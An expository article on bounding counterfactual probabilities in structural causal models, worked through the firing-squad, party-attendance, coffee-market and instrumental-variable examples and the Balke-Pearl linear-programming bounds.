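# Bounds on counterfactual probabilities when the structural equations are only partly known

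## Counterfactual probabilities and what the data leave open

A counterfactual probability is the probability that an outcome would have occurred if some cause had taken a different value, given what actually happened. An example is the probability that a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. Courts face such questions when a plaintiff blames a product for an illness, and epidemiologists face them when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular case of disease. The outcomes of earlier patients with and without the drug can support a forecast for the next patient, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient who died if she had not taken it.

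Bounds on counterfactual probabilities are a topic in causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data and assumptions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the current theory. They showed that data usually determine a counterfactual probability only to within an interval, whose width depends on how much the analyst knows about the mechanisms behind the data.

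### Models, interventions and the three steps

The formal setting is a structural causal model, a set of equations, one for each observed variable, that determine the variable as a function of its direct causes and background variables. Background variables are unobserved factors from outside the model, and their probability distribution is the only source of chance in it. A causal diagram is a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It shows which variables enter which equations, but not the form of the equations.

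Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, use a firing squad as their example. A captain signals either to shoot a prisoner or to release him. A rifleman, Bob, fires if and only if the captain signals to shoot. Other riflemen also obey the captain, so the prisoner dies if the captain signals to shoot or Bob fires. With C for the signal, B for Bob's shot and T for the death, the equations are B = C and T = B or C. The court's decision, which is outside the model, determines C.

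An intervention is an outside action that sets a variable to some value regardless of its usual causes. In the model, an intervention replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Y_x is the value Y would take if an intervention set X to x.

Suppose that Bob fired and the prisoner died. Would the prisoner have lived if Bob had held his fire? Balke and Pearl answer in three steps:

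1. Update the background variables on the evidence. Bob fired, so the captain must have given the signal, and C = 1.
2. Replace the equation of the variable in the "if" clause. B = C gives way to B = 0.
3. Predict the outcome from the altered equations. T = 0 or 1, which is 1, so the prisoner would have died anyway.

Someone who only learned that Bob had not fired would infer that there was no signal and that the prisoner was therefore alive. The second step blocks that inference, because an inaction forced on Bob from outside is no evidence about the captain. In a longer treatment of the same story, Balke and Pearl (1997), in *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, admit that this reading is controversial and does not fit every "if" sentence in ordinary speech. They defend it on practical grounds, arguing that the prisoner's wife will not bribe Bob to hold his fire because she knows that it would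 not save her husband.

When exceptions can occur, the first step yields probabilities instead of certainties. Suppose the captain signals release but the prisoner dies anyway. Bob may have fired without an order, or the prisoner may have died of fright. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would have lived in the first case and died in the second, so the probability that he would have lived depends on how likely each explanation is given the evidence.

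The steps are usually called abduction, action and prediction. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains, a query with no action step is an ordinary conditional probability, and a query with an action but no abduction is a prediction about an intervention. Counterfactuals in general need both abduction and action. The background variables connect the actual world to the imagined one because they keep the same values in each.

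This is also why the procedure needs equations. A causal Bayesian network consists of a diagram and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Pearl wrote in his 2000 book that the three steps work for such networks too. According to *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), Beckers later showed that they do not, although they are correct for models with equations.

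### Three states of knowledge

Balke and Pearl (1995) call a model parametric when the analyst knows the functional form of its equations, and nonparametric otherwise. For a nonparametric model, they write, "only bounds may be calculated". Their definition omits an intermediate case, in which the analyst knows the equations but not the distribution of the background variables. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) distinguish between the cases in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*.

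When the structural equations and the distribution of the background variables are both known, every counterfactual query has one answer, and the three steps compute it. Linear models with normally distributed background variables are the standard example.

When only the equations are known, the data restrict the background distribution but may not determine it. Zaffalon and colleagues give a small example. A background variable U has the values 0, 1 and 2, and an observed variable V equals 0 when U = 0 and 1 otherwise. Data on V, however plentiful, determine the probability that U = 0 and the combined probability of the other two values, but not how that combined probability divides between them. A query that depends on the division has a range of answers. The bounds are the lowest and highest values among all the models that share these equations and reproduce the data.

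If the analyst knows only the diagram, the equations may have any form. When the observed variables take finitely many values, the analyst can still list every possible mechanism and let a background variable determine which one applies. This gives a canonical model, whose background variables have finitely many values, enough to reproduce every counterfactual distribution that the diagram allows. The list will include mechanisms that an expert would have ruled out, so Zaffalon and colleagues speak of "a likely excess of caution". With these extra mechanisms, more models fit the data, and the interval is usually wider.

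Zaffalon and colleagues also argue that bounds derived from the diagram alone are not guaranteed to contain the true value. Mueller and colleagues (2022) had used the diagram and a sample of 700 patients to show that at most 0.015 of patients would recover with treatment but not without it. Zaffalon and colleagues construct a model with the same diagram in which this share is 0.15. However, the sample is very unlikely to have come from their model. The model implies recovery rates among women of 0.53 without treatment and 0.47 with it, while in the sample only 13 of 120 untreated women and 1 of 110 treated women recovered. Bounds computed from the model's own long-run frequencies would contain 0.15. The example therefore shows only that bounds computed from a sample are subject to its sampling error.

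### Would Bob have come to the party?

An example from *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) illustrates the third state of knowledge. Let X = 1 if Ann comes to a party and Y = 1 if Bob comes. Ann's attendance influences Bob's, and no unobserved cause affects both. We know from past parties that Bob comes with probability 0.9 when Ann comes, and stays away with probability 0.9 when she stays away. Tonight both are absent, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

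Any number of things may affect Bob's behaviour, such as an illness, a deadline or a quarrel. Each combination of them makes him respond to Ann in one of only four ways, called his response types.

| Response type | If Ann stays away | If Ann comes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never comes | absent | absent | q₀ |
| Follows Ann | absent | present | q₁ |
| Opposes Ann | present | absent | q₂ |
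| Always comes | present | present | q₃ |

A background variable with four values can therefore replace all the others without loss. Because Ann and Bob share no unobserved cause, the four probabilities are the same on nights when Ann comes and on nights when she does not. Bob turns up without Ann only if he opposes her or always comes, and he turns up with her only if he follows her or always comes. The data thus give two constraints:

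q₂ + q₃ = 0.1

q₁ + q₃ = 0.9

The four probabilities also sum to 1, so there are three equations for four unknowns, and one quantity stays free. Let q₃ = t. Then q₁ = 0.9 − t, q₂ = 0.1 − t and q₀ = t. No probability can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.1.

Now the three steps. Both are absent, which leaves two types for Bob, "never comes" and "follows Ann", with a combined probability of 0.9. Set X to 1. Of these two types, only the follower comes. Hence

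P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) = q₁ / (q₀ + q₁) = (0.9 − t) / 0.9.

At t = 0 the answer is 1, and at t = 0.1 it is 8/9. The data are consistent with every value from 8/9 to 1 and provide no basis for choosing among them.

Knowing Bob's motives can determine the answer exactly. If he misses Ann's parties only out of spite, when he does the opposite of whatever she does, then there is no "never comes" type, so t = 0 and the answer is 1. A spiteful Bob would have been at the party tonight, so his absence proves that he is not being spiteful. If instead Bob is never spiteful, then q₂ = 0, t = 0.1, and the answer is 8/9.

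In the 1994 paper, Balke and Pearl put the answer at 90% if Bob misses Ann's parties only because he is sometimes unable to attend. That figure holds if whatever keeps him away when she comes is independent of what he does when she stays at home. The probabilities then multiply: q₁ = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, q₀ = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and 0.81/0.9 = 0.9. But an illness that confines Bob to bed does so whether or not Ann goes out. His absence tonight then raises the probability that he is ill from 1/10 to 1/9, and the answer drops to 8/9. Balke and Pearl give 8/9 in their 1997 report, which uses the same numbers for a captain and a rifleman whose gun sometimes jams.

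In general, let p₁ be the probability that Bob comes when Ann comes, and p₀ the probability that he comes when she does not. The lower bound is max(0, p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀), and the upper bound is min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/(1 − p₀). Larger problems of this form call for linear programming, which finds the minimum and maximum of a linear expression under linear constraints.

The party interval is narrow because Bob's attendance tracks Ann's so closely. The 1997 report also includes a case where Bob comes half the time whatever Ann does. The answer to the party question is then 0 if Bob would stay away regardless of Ann on half of the nights and come regardless on the rest, but 1 if he follows her on half of the nights and does the opposite on the rest. Both produce the same observed frequencies, so the data allow any probability from 0 to 1.

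### Necessity, sufficiency and monotonicity

Three counterfactual probabilities recur throughout the literature. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define them for a cause X and an outcome Y that each either occur (1) or do not (0):

- The probability of necessity, PN, is P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Lawsuits over harm turn on it.
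- The probability of sufficiency, PS, is P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. It matters to a policy maker who wants to know what an exposure would do to healthy people who have so far escaped it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, is P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), the share of units (people, or nights in Bob's case) in which the outcome occurs with the cause and not without it.

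The party question asks for PS. PNS is simply q₁, the probability of the "follows Ann" type, and lies between 0.8 and 0.9. Tian and Pearl link the three by an identity:

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS.

The table of types shows why. On a night when Bob is a follower, he and Ann are either both present or both absent. PN is the share of followers among nights when both are present, and PS is the share among nights when both are absent. The identity adds these two groups of follower nights.

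A quantity is identified if the data distribution and the assumptions determine it uniquely. PS in the party example is not identified. Bounds are sharp if they form the narrowest interval that the data distribution and the assumptions allow. The interval from 8/9 to 1 is sharp because every value in it belongs to some model that fits the data. The interval from 0.5 to 1 also contains PS, but it is wider than necessary.

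Monotonicity is the assumption that the cause does not prevent the outcome in any unit. For Bob it means that he is never spiteful (q₂ = 0). Under this assumption all three quantities are identified, with PN and PS equal to 8/9 and PNS equal to 0.8. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor protects nobody. The party data cannot confirm the assumption, because they are consistent with any q₂ from 0 to 0.1. They could have refuted it by showing that Bob came less often with Ann than without her.

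### What a perfect experiment leaves open

A better study would not close the interval, because even the results of every possible experiment leave PNS unidentified. A randomised trial with millions of subjects, all of whom take exactly what the coin toss assigns, would give P(Y₁ = 1), the recovery rate if everybody took the drug, and P(Y₀ = 1), the rate if nobody did. Each rate is a sum over two response types, as in the party example, and adding subjects only makes the same two sums more precise. A third equation would have to come from people observed both with the drug and without it. Shpitser and Pearl (2007) point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that nobody can run an experiment in which the same person both receives a treatment and does not.

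If half of the patients in each arm of a trial recover, the drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Both cases produce the same trial results, although the difference matters to a doctor prescribing the drug.

PN and PS are even harder to bound, and Tian and Pearl show that trial results alone do not constrain either one. Both concern people who took or did not take the drug by their own choice, and a trial overrides that choice. To get informative bounds, an analyst must add data on what people choose outside a trial, or assume that there is no confounding, meaning that treatment and outcome share no unobserved causes.

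Some counterfactual probabilities do yield to such a mixture of data. Consider the people who declined the drug, and ask what share of them would have recovered with it. The trial gives the recovery rate for the whole population under the drug, ordinary records give the part of it that the drug's actual takers contribute, and the remainder belongs to the decliners:

P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0) = [P(Y₁ = 1) − P(X = 1, Y = 1)] / P(X = 0).

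Shpitser and Pearl note that this algebra works for any two-valued treatment, whatever the diagram. It does not work for PN or PS, where the evidence includes the person's outcome as well as her choice.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes experiments that sample directly from certain counterfactual distributions. In one design, the experimenter records which option a person was about to choose and only then randomises the option she gets. In another, the experimenter changes a cause only as an input to one mechanism. For example, auditors of a speeding-ticket system could change the colour of a car in the camera footage, so that the software processes a red car although the car driven was blue. The paper assumes that a unit can physically undergo a given causal mechanism at most once, because even after an antidote a patient is not quite the same as before.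 PNS requires the outcome mechanism to run twice on one person, with the cause and without it, so these designs cannot measure it directly either. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) works out which further quantities such experiments can identify and derives bounds for quantities that remain unidentified.

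## Exact answers when the equations are known

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, but an assumption about the form of the equations can sometimes replace the missing observation. The oldest such assumption is that every equation is linear, so that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a background variable called a disturbance. If the weights are known and the disturbances follow a known normal distribution, every counterfactual probability has a single exact value.

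### From path diagrams to policy

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced models of this kind in 1921. He drew an arrow from each cause to its effect and gave it a path coefficient, the amount by which the effect changes when the cause rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. He also found rules for reading correlations off the diagram. In *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, Pearl applies these rules to a model in which Z affects both X and Y, and X also affects Y. The coefficients are γ for Z → X, β for Z → Y and α for X → Y. If the disturbances are uncorrelated and every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is α + βγ. The βγ term comes from the common cause Z, so only α is an effect of X.

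The total effect of X on Y, written τ below, is the change in Y when an intervention raises X by one unit. In a diagram without feedback, multiplying the coefficients along each directed path from X to Y and adding the products gives τ.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo studied the harder case of two variables that affect each other, as in y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, writes that Haavelmo showed in 1943 that ax is not the average of y among cases with that value of x, because the disturbance ε₁ affects y, which affects x, so x depends on ε₁. Haavelmo interpreted the coefficient a using a hypothetical experiment in which a government sets x and observes y. To predict the result of holding national income constant, he added an adjustable term for government spending to the income equation and left the other equations unchanged.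 Strotz and Wold simplified this in 1960 by "wiping out" the equation of the controlled variable, which is the second of the three steps for evaluating a counterfactual.

The meaning of structural coefficients was still in dispute in 1992. The economist Arthur Goldberger held that ax is the expected value of y if x were fixed, and the statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it cannot be, since ax differs from the average of y given x. Pearl thinks both had a point, because structural coefficients cannot be defined from the joint distribution of the data alone.

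### Coffee and tea

In their 1995 paper, Balke and Pearl took Goldberger's supply and demand equations and added a second product. Let p be the price of coffee in dollars, q the household demand for coffee and r the household demand for tea:

p = 0.5q + ε_p

q = −1.8p + ε_q

r = p + ε_r

X is the price and Y is coffee demand. The disturbances are independent and normal, with means 0, 19 and 3 and variances 1, 3 and 2. ε_q includes household income and other influences on coffee demand, and ε_p includes the wages of coffee producers. Solving the equations gives an average price of 5, an average coffee demand of 10 and an average tea demand of 8.

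Suppose the government fixes the price at $7. Then p = 7 replaces the first equation, and expected coffee demand is 19 − 1.8 × 7 = 6.40.

Now suppose that tea demand, before any price control, stands at only 4. What would coffee demand be if the price were 7? The first step is to update the disturbances. For normal variables the rule is

E[ε_q | r] = E[ε_q] + Cov(ε_q, r)/Var(r) × (r − E[r]),

which gives 19 + (0.79/2.48) × (4 − 8) = 17.73. Households buy less tea when coffee is cheap, so the low figure for tea suggests cheap coffee, and cheap coffee suggests that something is depressing the demand for it. The second step replaces the price equation as before, and the third gives 17.73 − 12.6 = 5.13.

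The answer depends on the order of events. If tea demand reaches 4 only after the government has fixed the price, the answer stays at 6.40, because tea demand then depends on a known price and its own disturbance, neither of which carries any information about ε_q.

Observing a price of 7 gives a very different expected demand, 9.66. A price that high, if nobody imposed it, probably results from strong demand, so the expected value of ε_q rises to 22.26. A regression of demand on price has a slope of only −0.17 in this market. An adviser who relied on it would tell the government that a $7 price reduces demand by a third of a unit, when the expected reduction is 3.6 units. Goldberger's reading fits the coefficient of −1.8, while the average that Wermuth had in mind changes with price at the regression slope of −0.17.

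### A formula for the mean

The three steps collapse into one line when the question is about an average. Judea Pearl (2007), in *Counterfactuals in linear systems*, gives a short proof. In a linear model, Y = τX + W, where W collects everything that reaches Y other than through X. An intervention on X leaves W as it was, so Y_x = τx + W. Given evidence e, the expected value of W is E[Y | e] − τE[X | e], and therefore

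E[Y_x | e] = E[Y | e] + τ(x − E[X | e]).

The counterfactual average of Y is the estimate of Y from the evidence plus the effect of moving X from its estimated value to x. The proof does not assume that the disturbances are normal. Normality only makes the conditional averages of X and Y easy to compute.

In the coffee market, τ is −1.8. A tea demand of 4 implies an expected coffee demand of 10.13 and an expected coffee price of 4.22, so the formula gives 10.13 − 1.8 × (7 − 4.22) = 5.13, as before. Balke and Pearl comment that the price control hurts coffee demand more when tea demand is known to be 4, with an expected drop of 5 units instead of 3.6. Each dollar of price increase has the same effect in both cases, but the drop is larger because the price probably starts further below $7.

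Mistakes are common when the evidence is about something that the cause affects. In another of Pearl's examples, education affects skill, and skill alone affects salary. Take a worker with skill z and ask what she would earn with x years of education. A different education would have given her a different skill, so her skill can't be held at z. Let both coefficients be 1, and let education and the disturbance of skill each have mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of her skill is then due to her education and half to other things. Setting her education to x replaces only the first half, so her expected salary is x + z/2. Holding her skill fixed would wrongly give z.

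### What to measure

Balke and Pearl's procedure starts from the distribution of the disturbances, which nobody observes. Cai and Kuroki (2005), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models*, rewrote it in terms of the total effect and the covariances of observed variables. Their formula for the mean is the one above. For a single piece of evidence R, their formula for the variance of Y_x is

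Var(Y | X) + (τ − β)² Var(X) − (b_Y − τb_X)² Var(R),

where β is the slope in a regression of Y on X, and b_Y and b_X are the slopes in regressions of Y and X on R. The first term is the variation in Y that X does not account for. The second depends on the gap between the effect and the regression slope, and vanishes without confounding. The third is the reduction in uncertainty due to the evidence. With tea demand as the evidence, the three terms are 1.71, 1.29 and 0.25, which gives a variance of 2.75.

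Without the tea figure, the variance is 3.00, compared with 1.73 in an uncontrolled market. Cai and Kuroki show that fixing a cause can make the outcome more variable when the cause's effect on the outcome and the spurious correlation between them have opposite signs. Here, a surge in demand normally raises the price, which dampens the surge, and fixing the price removes this damping.

Because the disturbances are normal, the mean and variance determine the distribution, and therefore any counterfactual probability. At a price of $7, the probability that households would want at least 8 units of coffee is about 18 per cent with no evidence and about 4 per cent given a tea demand of 4.

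Cai and Kuroki's derivation covers only diagrams without feedback, whereas in the coffee market price and demand affect each other. *Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model* (Kuroki, 2017) extends the formulas for the mean and variance to feedback loops that settle down and to disturbances that are not normal. The coffee loop settles because an extra unit of demand raises the price by 0.5, which lowers demand by 0.9, and each further round is smaller than the last. The evidence may also be a range, such as "the patient is more than 60 years of age". A manufacturer could ask how products whose measurements fell outside the permitted limits would have turned out under a different process.

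To use these results, an analyst must measure X, Y, the evidence variables and any other variables needed to estimate τ. The other path coefficients can remain unknown. Cai and Kuroki give two ways to estimate τ in diagrams without feedback. One is to find a back-door set, a set of measured variables that X does not affect and that together block every non-causal connection between X and Y. The total effect τ is then the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and that set. In the Wright-style diagram above, Z is such a set, so adjusting for it gives α.

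The other is to find an instrument, a variable that affects Y only through X and shares no unobserved cause with it. The coffee example requires something of this sort, because data on p, q and r alone do not determine the effect of price on demand, −1.8. A model in which demand does not affect price, and the effect of price on demand is only −0.17, fits those data equally well. Producers' wages, which appear in Goldberger's price equation but not in his demand equation, can serve as the instrument if they are unrelated to the unobserved influences on demand. Among households with the same income, the covariance of wages with demand divided by the covariance of wages with price equals −1.8.

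### One effect for every unit

Suppose that an analyst knows both the price and the demand. With X = x′ and Y = y′ as the evidence, no averaging remains, and

Y_x = y′ + τ(x − x′).

Exact counterfactuals are easiest to calculate in a linear model. For example, if demand is 11 units at $5, it would be exactly 7.4 units at $7. The probability of necessity (PN) depends on the same kind of evidence, and trial results alone do not constrain it.

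In a linear equation with an added disturbance, X has the same effect on every unit. Units have different disturbances, but each unit's disturbance stays the same when X changes, so one potential outcome determines the other. Pearl calls this effect homogeneity and warns that it may exclude applications with very different subpopulations. Effect homogeneity also makes the average effect among people who chose a treatment equal to the average effect among everybody, however they chose.

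Statisticians call the assumption unit treatment additivity. Battey and Edgar (2026), in *Treatment Effect*, trace it to R. A. Fisher's early work on the design of experiments. In their simplest example, individual i has the outcome γᵢ + εᵢ without treatment and γᵢ + Δ + εᵢ with it. Crucially, the same εᵢ appears in both expressions. According to the textbook section *Problem of causal inference*, mainstream statistics "silently accepted" the assumption.

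A good fit to the data does not show that the assumed equations are correct. In a hypothetical large randomised trial of tutoring, scores are normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 15 and means of 100 without tutoring and 110 with it. A pupil without tutoring scored 85. If tutoring adds 10 points for everyone, she would have scored 95 with it. If a pupil's score with tutoring is unrelated to her score without it, the best guess is 110. If tutoring reverses the order, so that the pupils who do worst without it do best with it, she would have scored 125. All three assumptions imply the same distribution of scores in each group.

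Pearl slightly overstates the case when he writes that experiments can refute linearity but not homogeneity. If everyone gains 10 points, the two groups must have the same spread, so a trial that found standard deviations of 15 and 20 would refute the assumption. But equal spreads cannot confirm it, as the tutoring case shows. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects to counterfactual modelling in general on the grounds that its conclusions may depend on such assumptions, which nobody can check empirically.

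Battey and Edgar defend stable effects as a scientific aim. They argue that an average over individuals with different effects can change with every new sample, and that systematic differences between units should be explained, which a model can do by letting the effect depend on measured characteristics. But they agree that a constant difference is unrealistic when the outcome is binary. If a drug had the same effect on everyone, it would have to cure all patients, harm all of them or make no difference to anyone. Bob attends 10 per cent of parties when Ann is absent and 90 per cent when she is there, so her effect on his attendance cannot be the same at every party.

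For binary outcomes, Battey and Edgar prefer a constant shift in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. A treatment that multiplies everyone's odds of recovery by four would raise some patients' chance of recovery from 50 to 80 per cent and others' from 90 to about 97 per cent. But this formula, even if known exactly, does not link a patient's outcomes with and without treatment as the shared εᵢ does. Among patients whose chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the share who would recover only with the treatment could be anything from 30 to 50 per cent.

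## Bounds without a functional form, 1989 to 1997

A linear model gives exact counterfactuals because its equations specify how each person would respond to a treatment they did not take. Without such equations, the data still rule out some answers. The epidemiologist James Robins, in a 1989 chapter on AIDS treatment trials, and the economist Charles Manski, in a 1990 article, derived bounds on treatment effects without assuming a functional form. The textbook chapter *Bounds Estimation* describes Manski as preferring a range to "precisely estimated nonsense". By 1997, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl had developed a mechanical procedure for finding the narrowest possible bounds.

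### One missing outcome per person

Let X = 1 if a patient takes a drug and Y = 1 if she recovers. To find P(Y₁ = 1), the recovery rate if everybody took the drug, split the population by what people actually did:

P(Y₁ = 1) = P(Y = 1, X = 1) + P(Y₁ = 1, X = 0).

The data give the first term, because people who took the drug show how they respond to it. The second term concerns people who did not take it. Perhaps none of them would have recovered with the drug, or perhaps all of them would, so this term can be anything from 0 to P(X = 0). Adding P(X = 0) to the first term gives everybody except the people who took the drug and did not recover. Hence

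P(Y = 1, X = 1) ≤ P(Y₁ = 1) ≤ 1 − P(Y = 0, X = 1).

The same argument works for either treatment. If y means recovery and y′ means no recovery, then P(x, y) ≤ P(Y_x = 1) ≤ 1 − P(x, y′). The width of this interval is the share of people who did not take x.

The average effect of the drug is P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1). Its lower bound is the lowest possible value of the first rate minus the highest possible value of the second, and its upper bound is the highest possible value of the first minus the lowest possible value of the second. If s is the share of people who either took the drug and recovered or did neither, the average effect lies between s − 1 and s.

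The width of the interval is 1 whatever the data. Exactly one of each person's two outcomes is unobserved, so the share of people without an observed Y₁ and the share without an observed Y₀ add up to 1. Without data, the effect could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the data halve the range. But the remaining interval always includes zero. If 40 per cent of people took the drug and recovered and 30 per cent neither took it nor recovered, the effect is between −0.3 and 0.7, and a larger sample would not narrow that interval.

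### Adding an instrument

Suppose now that a trial randomly assigns patients to the drug (Z = 1) or to no drug (Z = 0), but some patients do not comply. Those who feel worse on the drug may stop taking it, so a comparison of takers with non-takers is confounded. Z can still serve as an instrument, because randomisation ensures that Z and recovery share no causes, and a placebo helps prevent assignment from affecting recovery except through the drug.

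Here p(yx.z) means P(Y = y, X = x | Z = z). For example, p(10.1) is the share of patients in the drug arm who did not take the drug and recovered.

Because assignment is random, P(Y₁ = 1) is the same in both arms, and so is P(Y₀ = 1). The argument of Robins and Manski applies within each arm, and the analyst may use whichever arm is more informative. The drug arm normally has more takers, so it says more about Y₁, and the other arm says more about Y₀:

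p(11.1) ≤ P(Y₁ = 1) ≤ 1 − p(01.1)

p(10.0) ≤ P(Y₀ = 1) ≤ 1 − p(00.0)

Subtracting as before gives

p(11.1) + p(00.0) − 1 ≤ average effect ≤ 1 − p(01.1) − p(10.0).

Balke and Pearl call these the natural bounds. (*Bounds Estimation* uses the same name for Manski's interval without an instrument.) Their width is P(X = 0 | Z = 1) + P(X = 1 | Z = 0), the sum of the non-compliance rates in the two arms. This equals 1 minus the amount by which assignment raises the share of takers. If assignment raises this share from 20 to 90 per cent, the interval has width 0.3. If assignment does not change the share, the width is 1, as if there were no instrument. Perfect compliance gives an exact answer.

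Trials usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in recovery between the arms regardless of what patients took. If ITT stands for that difference, the natural bounds become

ITT − p(10.1) − p(01.0) ≤ average effect ≤ ITT + p(00.1) + p(11.0).

The effect of taking the drug can therefore differ from the effect of being assigned to it by at most certain shares of non-compliers, which the trial measures.

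An analyst can also use the other arm for Y₁, the other arm for Y₀, or both. This gives four lower and four upper bounds on the effect, all valid. The best interval from this approach runs from the greatest lower bound to the least upper bound.

### Sixteen types of patient

Balke and Pearl asked whether more could be learned from the data. Their method extends the response types of the party example, in which Bob always came, never came, came only if Ann did, or came only if she didn't. A patient in a trial has two response types, one for how her treatment depends on her assignment and one for how her recovery depends on her treatment.

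By compliance, a patient is a never-taker, a complier, a defier (who takes the drug only if assigned not to) or an always-taker. By response, she never recovers, is helped by the drug, is hurt by it or always recovers. Here "hurt" means that she recovers only without the drug. As with Bob, unobserved factors matter only through the type they produce, so every patient falls into one of sixteen cells:

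| | Never recovers | Helped | Hurt | Always recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taker | q₀₀ | q₀₁ | q₀₂ | q₀₃ |
| Complier | q₁₀ | q₁₁ | q₁₂ | q₁₃ |
| Defier | q₂₀ | q₂₁ | q₂₂ | q₂₃ |
| Always-taker | q₃₀ | q₃₁ | q₃₂ | q₃₃ |

The sixteen probabilities are unknown. The method does not restrict how compliance and response are related, so confounding can take any form. For example, if the patients whom the drug would hurt are the ones who avoid it, q₀₂ is large and q₃₂ is small. The instrument assumptions are that assignment affects a patient's outcome only through whether she takes the drug, and that the sixteen probabilities are the same in both arms.

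Each observed frequency is a sum of four unknowns. A patient in the no-drug arm who neither takes the drug nor recovers must be a never-taker or a complier, and must be someone who never recovers or whom the drug would help. This gives the first of eight equations:

p(00.0) = q₀₀ + q₀₁ + q₁₀ + q₁₁

p(01.0) = q₂₀ + q₂₂ + q₃₀ + q₃₂

p(10.0) = q₀₂ + q₀₃ + q₁₂ + q₁₃

p(11.0) = q₂₁ + q₂₃ + q₃₁ + q₃₃

p(00.1) = q₀₀ + q₀₁ + q₂₀ + q₂₁

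p(01.1) = q₁₀ + q₁₂ + q₃₀ + q₃₂

p(10.1) = q₀₂ + q₀₃ + q₂₂ + q₂₃

p(11.1) = q₁₁ + q₁₃ + q₃₁ + q₃₃

The frequencies in each arm add up to 1, so only seven of the equations are independent, and nine of the sixteen unknowns remain free. The average effect is the share of patients whom the drug helps minus the share whom it hurts:

(q₀₁ + q₁₁ + q₂₁ + q₃₁) − (q₀₂ + q₁₂ + q₂₂ + q₃₂).

Minimising this expression subject to the eight equations, with no q below zero, gives the lower bound, and maximising it gives the upper bound. Both problems are linear programs. The bounds are sharp because the list of types is complete, so each solution is a possible population that would produce the observed frequencies. Every value between the bounds is also possible, because a mixture of two solutions is also a solution.

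A different query requires changing only the expression. The sum of the helped column, q₀₁ + q₁₁ + q₂₁ + q₃₁, is the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). The sum of the helped and always-recovers columns is P(Y₁ = 1).

Standard software solves a program of this size immediately. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) runs it in the HiGHS solver with defiers included. When several variables qualify as instruments for the same effect, the paper computes an interval from each and takes their intersection. Palmer's *bpbounds* package computes the bounds for instruments with two or three values, even when one study measured the treatment and another the outcome.

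### From a program to a formula

A solver gives a lower and an upper bound for one data set. Balke and Pearl used duality, a general property of linear programs, to derive formulas for the bounds that work for any data set.

A weighted sum of the eight observed frequencies, with positive or negative weights, can give a lower bound on the drug's average effect. Each of the sixteen types of patient contributes to exactly two frequencies, one in each arm. A complier whom the drug helps, for example, contributes to p(00.0) and p(11.1). The sum is a valid lower bound whenever, for every type, the two relevant weights add up to no more than the drug's effect on that type, which is 1 for patients it helps, −1 for patients it hurts and 0 for the rest. Averaging over the population then shows that the weighted sum cannot exceed the average effect.

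Take a weight of 1 on p(11.1), a weight of −1 on each of p(11.0), p(10.0), p(01.1) and p(10.1), and 0 on the other three. The totals for the sixteen types are:

| | Never recovers (effect 0) | Helped (effect 1) | Hurt (effect −1) | Always recovers (effect 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taker | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Complier | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Defier | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Always-taker | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

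In every column, the total is at most the effect shown at the top, so p(11.1) − p(10.0) − p(11.0) − p(01.1) − p(10.1) is a valid lower bound on the average effect.

Finding the weights that give the highest lower bound is itself a linear program, called the dual, and its maximum equals the minimum in the original program. The permitted weights form a region with flat sides, and a linear expression reaches its maximum over such a region at one of its corners, called vertices. The rules for permitted weights depend only on the types, so the vertices are the same whatever the data, although the data determine which vertex is best. An analyst can therefore find the vertices once, write down the weighted sum for each and take the largest.

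Balke used the seven independent equations to eliminate seven unknowns, then had a computer list the eight vertices of the resulting dual. The upper bound needs no separate search. Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds in Instrumental Variable Models* that exchanging the labels of the two treatments reverses the sign of the effect, so each term in the lower bound also yields a term in the upper bound.

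The average effect is at least the largest entry in the left column below and at most the smallest entry in the right column.

| Lower terms | Upper terms |
|---|---|
| p(11.1) + p(00.0) − 1 | 1 − p(01.1) − p(10.0) |
| p(11.0) + p(00.1) − 1 | 1 − p(01.0) − p(10.1) |
| p(11.1) + p(00.1) − 1 | p(11.1) + p(00.1) |
| p(11.0) + p(00.0) − 1 | p(11.0) + p(00.0) |
| p(11.1) − p(10.0) − p(11.0) − p(01.1) − p(10.1) | p(11.1) + p(11.0) + p(10.0) + p(00.1) − p(10.1) |
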